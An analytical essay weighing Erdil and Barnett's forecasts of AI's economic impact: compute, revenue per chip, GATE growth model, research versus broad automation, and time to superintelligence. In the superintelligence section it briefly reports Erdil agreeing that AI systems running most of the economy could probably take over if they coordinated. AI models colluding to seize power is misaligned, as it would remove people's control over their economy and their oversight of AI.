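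The choice of target matters much more. Erdil wrote that AI would have to match the people who do remote work, but he then counted the brains of everyone on Earth, including children and farmers, for 24 hours a day. If a billion people instead do remote-capable work for 40 hours a week, the operations their brains perform while working average about 2.4 × 10^23 per second over the whole week. That is about 40 times less than Erdil's total, and the world's chips would pass it in 2029 at 2.5-fold growth.

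It is also uncertain whether AI needs as much computing power as the brain. In March 2025, Erdil treated the brain's computing power as an amount that should be enough for human-level AI, given a good enough algorithm. A month later he treated it as a minimum. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, estimated that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, or fragment of a word. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, the model would use a fiftieth of Erdil's figure for a brain.

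Erdil expects this advantage to disappear, again because of Moravec's paradox. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require an agent. Agents also produce many tokens of reasoning for each action. If the trend continues, the last remote jobs that AI learns will be the most expensive to automate. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it does not imply that the advantage will end at exactly the computing power of a brain.

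He supported it with data on revenue per chip. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 (then a standard Nvidia AI chip) or its equivalent. That was close to world output per person and had not grown since ChatGPT's release, even though models had become far more capable.

A rough update gives a similar number. Erdil counted computing power equal to about 4 million H100s in late 2024, which would have grown to about 18 million by August 2026 at 2.5-fold growth a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that the market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year, or about $11,000 per chip. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fifteenfold over the same period, much faster than the number of chips. Either they used a much larger share of the world's chips, or each of their chips earned more. Anthropic also stated in its filing that compute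 bought on short notice cost significantly more than compute under long contracts, so buyers seem to expect extra chips to pay off.

### How the predictions have turned out

Erdil had conceded by March 2025 that he was too pessimistic about revenue and mathematics. Revenue has since exceeded his 2023 forecast by even more. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was about $81 billion in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

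His remarks to Patel about mathematical creativity are also out of date. In April 2025 he said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. He said the models knew more than any person but had not made even a small new connection between two fields. By August 2026, Cotra was describing a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. Proving a theorem is different from inventing a concept, but Erdil had claimed that models did not innovate in mathematics even in small ways, which is no longer true.

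His predictions about everyday tasks were more accurate. In the same interview, he said that AI agents could not yet book a flight properly and guessed that they would learn to by the end of 2025. He did not think this would matter much, because booking is a small part of even a travel agent's job, and the hard part is combining many such tasks. Cotra similarly thought AI seemed to have every component needed to organize a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but she could not find a clear case of it doing so. She considered planning a wedding for 100 still well beyond its abilities.

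Video games are a closer test of Erdil's argument, because a person can usually learn an unfamiliar one without much trouble. In 2025 he thought AI was still very far from playing an arbitrary new game from Steam, and Besiroglu said finishing one would be a substantial reason to change his mind. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after months of play, and Anthropic's Fable finished the remake *FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. Both games have many walkthroughs online. In the newer card game *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

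Erdil's predictions for 2027, that AI will beat any Steam game and fold laundry at roughly human speed, test the same argument. Folding laundry is not remote work, but handling cloth is the kind of skill that AI should acquire late, according to Moravec's paradox. If both predictions come true, AI will have gained the abilities he thought hardest for it much sooner than his 2025 arguments implied. That should change his 2040 median only a little, since he already expects it. If the predictions fail, he would have a stronger reason to move his median to a later date.

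AI's success in mathematics has changed Erdil's forecast less than other people's. A person who can prove difficult theorems is usually competent at many other things, but Erdil thinks the same doesn't hold for AI, because mathematics is where machines should do well first. Besiroglu pointed out in 2025 that the model that seemed best at competitive programming was not the best at helping people write software. Moravec's paradox explains why mathematics came early, but not why AI reached Olympiad gold in about half the time Erdil had expected. Whatever made him underestimate that speed could also affect his forecasts for other work.

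Critics such as Patel give mathematics more weight because they think the results of AI research are similarly easy to check. Redwood's experience supports this view for well-specified software, but most machine learning research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgment.

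## Why they expect the whole economy, not research alone, to drive the change

Erdil and Barnett also expect a feedback loop, but theirs runs through the whole economy. AI systems take over ordinary jobs, so the economy produces more. Companies invest part of the extra output in chips, power plants, factories and robots, and the new chips run more AI workers. Wider use also generates data that AI can use to learn more jobs. In their Epoch AI article on broad automation, they called this process a "general automation explosion".

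The loop can speed up because AI removes a limit on ordinary investment. A country can double its machines in a few years but not its workers, and extra machines are worth less when nobody is free to use them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that AI "scales like capital, yet functions like labor". Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that China's boom was a partial precedent. China accumulated capital and adopted new technology very quickly, but its labor force did not grow to match.

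Erdil put the elasticity of output at about 0.6 for labor and 0.3 for capital, so 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%. Doubling labor alone would then raise output by 52%, doubling capital alone by 23%, and doubling both by 87%. Erdil and Barnett think a larger economy also becomes more productive, through research and through practice at making things. If these productivity gains make output more than double each time inputs double, growth accelerates.

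### GATE, a model of the loop

Epoch AI built a simulation of this process, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and described it in *GATE* (2025). It has three parts:

- **AI development.** Spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which is the number of operations the chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
- **Automation.** Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task. The compute left for running AI determines how many AI workers are available for those tasks.
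- **The economy.** AI workers, people and capital produce output. People consume some of it, and the rest pays for more chips, research and other capital.

In the model, a single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximize total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Costs rise steeply when chip production expands quickly, which limits how many chips the planner can buy. Users can add a resource that never grows, such as land, and choose whether people who lose their jobs to AI move to other work or leave the labor force.

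*GATE* models research with almost the same equation used in the debate about a software-only singularity, but it measures research effort in dollars. AI therefore speeds up research by making the economy richer, and AI researchers have no separate role. This makes the model useful for working out what the economy-wide loop implies, but it cannot be used to test whether a loop confined to research would be faster.

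It also leaves out any shortage of data, the input that Erdil and Barnett stress most after compute, which makes automation look too easy. Leaving out productivity growth unrelated to AI makes economic growth look too low. Real investors are less certain than the planner, so they would probably invest less. An optional setting allows for this.

### What research has contributed to growth

Erdil and Barnett's evidence for the importance of ordinary work comes from US data from 1988 to 2022. Labor productivity, or output per hour, grew about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning workers had more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that additional labor and capital do not explain.

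The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of annual labor productivity growth to private research. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, based on a separate estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. The total, 0.4 points, is about a fifth of labor productivity growth. They credit much of the rest to better management, the spread of knowledge, and learning by doing, which means getting better at making something by making a lot of it. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, a ratio close to that of their contributions to growth.

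In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett estimated that labor's elasticity of 0.6 is about five times that of research, which puts research at about 0.12. They added that the country spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, and concluded that AI would create more value by doing whatever people are paid the most to do.

The conclusion depends on how many AI workers there are. The elasticity for research is a fifth of that for labor, but research uses only a twentieth of the labor, so the first AI workers would add about four times as much in research as elsewhere. Ordinary work becomes the better use of AI workers only once research already has many of them. The table below assumes that each AI worker equals one average person and that all of them go either to research or to ordinary work. The last column uses an elasticity of 0.3, which Erdil and Barnett took from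 a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

| AI workers, compared with the human workforce | Output if all do ordinary work | Output if all do research (elasticity 0.12) | Output if all do research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% as many | 1.03 times today's | 1.09 times | 1.23 times |
| The same number | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Ten times as many | 4.2 times | 1.9 times | 4.9 times |

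Both research columns overstate the effect of adding researchers alone, because the elasticities are for research spending, which also covers equipment. Research also takes years to produce benefits. Erdil and Barnett reject the 0.3 figure because it assumes that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. With their own figure, broad automation contributes far more than research once AI workers greatly outnumber people. But research is probably the more valuable use of a small AI workforce, if AI can do it.

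One objection is that research is worth far more than researchers earn, because its benefits spread to people who never pay for them. On the Epoch AI podcast, Erdil said he did not find it plausible that these unpaid benefits were large enough to change the conclusion. Barnett replied that, even if they were, a company like Anthropic would not devote most of its inference compute to biology, since it would earn little of the benefit. This is a good reply about biology, but it works less well for AI research, because a company that finds a better algorithm can keep it secret and use it in its own models.

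Past shares may also be a poor guide to a world with millions of AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett answered that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines had already automated much of research without causing an explosion. But people still had to direct those tools, so their history is weak evidence of what would happen if researchers themselves became abundant.

Patel's more basic objection in the 2025 interview was that the obvious difference between 1750 and today is technology. Companies buy computers because somebody invented them, yet growth accounting counts the purchase as capital. In standard growth models, capital deepening continues in the long run only because productivity keeps rising. If so, research explains half of US growth rather than a fifth, since it explains half of total factor productivity growth.

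Erdil replied that invention and investment depend on each other. Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to make a practical light bulb, and then build power plants and lines because homes had no electricity. Barnett and colleagues gave medical examples. Nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the scanners needed supplies of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it had little effect on health until wartime industry learned to produce it in bulk.

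Newer data on companies offers some support for this. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by the economist Fort and co-authors, who found that companies still turn research into ideas, and ideas into growth, about as well as before. Other trends that affect all companies have been holding growth down, so more ideas alone might raise growth less than expected. But if the returns to research are not falling, there is also one less reason to expect a research loop to slow down.

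### Would AI replace researchers first?

Even if research is the best use of the first AI workers, those workers may not be able to do it. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that O*NET, a US occupational survey, lists for medical scientists. They judged whether AI could do each one with abstract reasoning alone, which they defined broadly enough to include writing and coding. They thought it could do six, including writing papers and grant applications, but only one of the five most important. Tasks they thought it could not do this way included preparing tissue samples and planning studies.

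Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that needed only abstract reasoning, those that needed complex computer use, and those that needed a person physically present. Much of the work fell into the last two groups. They inferred that by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

The labels are rough judgments, and counting tasks does not show how much time each takes or how much faster research would go if AI did only some of them. The result also applies poorly to AI research, where an experiment is a program running on chips. That work requires complex computer use and good judgment, but almost no wet laboratory work.

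Erdil told Patel that real AI research involves huge codebases and vague instructions, whereas tests of AI research ability used small, artificial problems with clear scores. In a May 2025 essay, Erdil and colleagues predicted that software engineering might be both one of the first and one of the last white-collar jobs to be automated, because AI would soon write most code but could not fully replace engineers until it could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer.

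The first half of that prediction came true quickly. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI labs now coded entirely through AI systems. He concluded that AI could automate a major component of AI research and development. Engineers at Mechanize also came to spend most of their time directing coding agents because writing code by hand was too slow.

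AI research is a good candidate for early automation because its workers are very expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, a failed experiment usually does little harm, and the companies building AI know this work better than any other. That doesn't mean AI can already do the whole job. Even Patel, who expects AI to match the best AI researchers soon, thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. AI research may therefore be automated before most office work, and medical research after it.

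### A robot economy in the desert

Patel also suggested that rapid growth could bypass most of the economy. AI systems could build a city in the desert modeled on Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing center, with robot factories that build more robot factories and possibly its own biology and chemistry labs. Shops and restaurants elsewhere might hardly change.

Erdil agreed that this looked "much more plausible than a software-only singularity", because the supply of chips and robots would grow along with the software. He thought the loop could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, though probably larger than one city. He accepted that the fastest growth might at first cover a small part of the Earth's surface, and that the United States could grow explosively even if no other country adopted AI.

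Erdil objected that building a separate economy would be inefficient. The chip industry uses materials and machines from all over the world, and reproducing its suppliers in the desert would cost more than buying from them. The desert economy would also have less data. Today's models learned from text that people around the world put online over about 30 years. Erdil said it would be very difficult to train a leading model on only 100 billion tokens, and that learning new jobs may require similarly broad data. Companies already collect some of this data from the many people who use their products. OpenAI, for example, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better.

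Erdil and colleagues compared training AI on the little data available about real work to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. They proposed training models first on recordings of professionals at work, then by reinforcement learning in realistic practice environments. Eventually the models would learn from their own successes and failures on the job.

The last of these stages needs wide deployment, but the earlier ones may not. Mechanize sells simulated work to AI labs, and AI already helps create its tasks. Skills may also transfer more easily than Erdil expected. According to Jang, who writes about robotics, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can now handle some robotic tasks fairly well, even though they are general models, not specialized robot controllers. That is still far from running a factory, where rare failures can be expensive.

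Erdil suspected that people imagine isolated AI economies partly because they expect governments to block AI everywhere else. He thought they were generalizing from technologies such as supersonic flight, where the benefits of looser rules would be modest. He expected AI to be worth so much more that at least some countries would allow it, and others would have to follow or fall behind. In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues went further and called full automation inevitable. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejected this determinism and argued that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. If Drago is right and many countries keep AI out of ordinary jobs, a separate AI economy becomes more attractive, even if it is less efficient.

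### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Barnett is 70% to 80% confident that human-level AI would bring 30% growth, which leaves a considerable chance that the loop will fall short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* notes that growth at that rate would double the world economy every two to three years. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has the resources to make the present economy 30 times bigger. Besiroglu had a partial answer in the interview with Patel, where he said that most growth since the Industrial Revolution has come from new kinds of products rather than more of the old ones.

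Besiroglu based his positive case for fast growth on a simple calculation. An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and does roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn a US wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months. He inferred that the economy might double in about a year. But wages would fall if AI workers became plentiful, and a chip needs power, buildings and often a robot body before it can replace a worker.

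*A.I. and Our Economic Future* also considers an acceleration possible, but expects "weak links" to slow it. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Erdil accepted that such bottlenecks exist but wanted critics to specify which tasks would limit output and by how much. He also pointed out that people whose jobs were automated could move into the remaining ones. If a third of workers did so and the remaining tasks were a strict bottleneck, output could rise by 50%. That large gain would happen only once, so sustained growth of 30% would need AI to do the remaining work too.

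Erdil and Besiroglu did not find superintelligence a useful concept for thinking about this change. Besiroglu expects systems that far exceed human ability, but he noted that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it will not surpass people at everything at once. Growth could accelerate before AI is better at every task, or fail to accelerate even after that if the AI is too slow or expensive. Erdil added that on a graph of a Go program's improving skill, human level is just another point on the curve.

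Erdil and Barnett's argument is reasonable for forecasting growth, but it leaves out other reasons to care about superintelligence. Erdil agreed that a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann would increase growth much more than a million average people, so exceptional ability matters as well as the number of workers. He also agreed that AI systems running most of the economy could probably take over if they coordinated. When they would gain that power is a separate question from how fast the economy grows.

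Nobody knows how much more computing power superintelligence would need than AGI. As an illustration, suppose it needs 100 times as much. For the last column of the table, suppose instead that it needs 100 times as much effective compute, and that software efficiency continues to triple every year.

| Growth in computing power | Time to 100 times the computing power | Time to 100 times the effective compute |
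|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, matching the economy | 17.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 56% a year (the economy grows 30% and chips give 20% more computing power per dollar) | 10.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Doubles every year, matching the economy | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent rate | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |

If Erdil and Barnett are right that software progress depends on growth in experimental compute, the last column is probably too optimistic in the upper rows, because software would not keep tripling with compute growing only 30% a year. Their view implies a gap of several years, and perhaps more than a decade, unless a software-only singularity shortens it or superintelligence needs much less than 100 times the compute.

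Chip production is growing faster than the economy, but it can do so only until it takes up a large share of output. A hundredfold increase at the recent rate would raise annual spending on data center chips about 40-fold, from roughly $430 billion to $17 trillion, or around 15% of today's world output. If AGI arrived soon, the world could just about afford this. But Erdil estimated in 2025 that the world would already be spending $10 trillion a year on computing power in the 2040s. If AGI arrived then, another 40-fold increase would cost several times today's world output, so computing power could grow only about as fast as the economy and better chips allowed. Without a software-only singularity, a later AGI would therefore probably also mean a longer wait between AGI and superintelligence.
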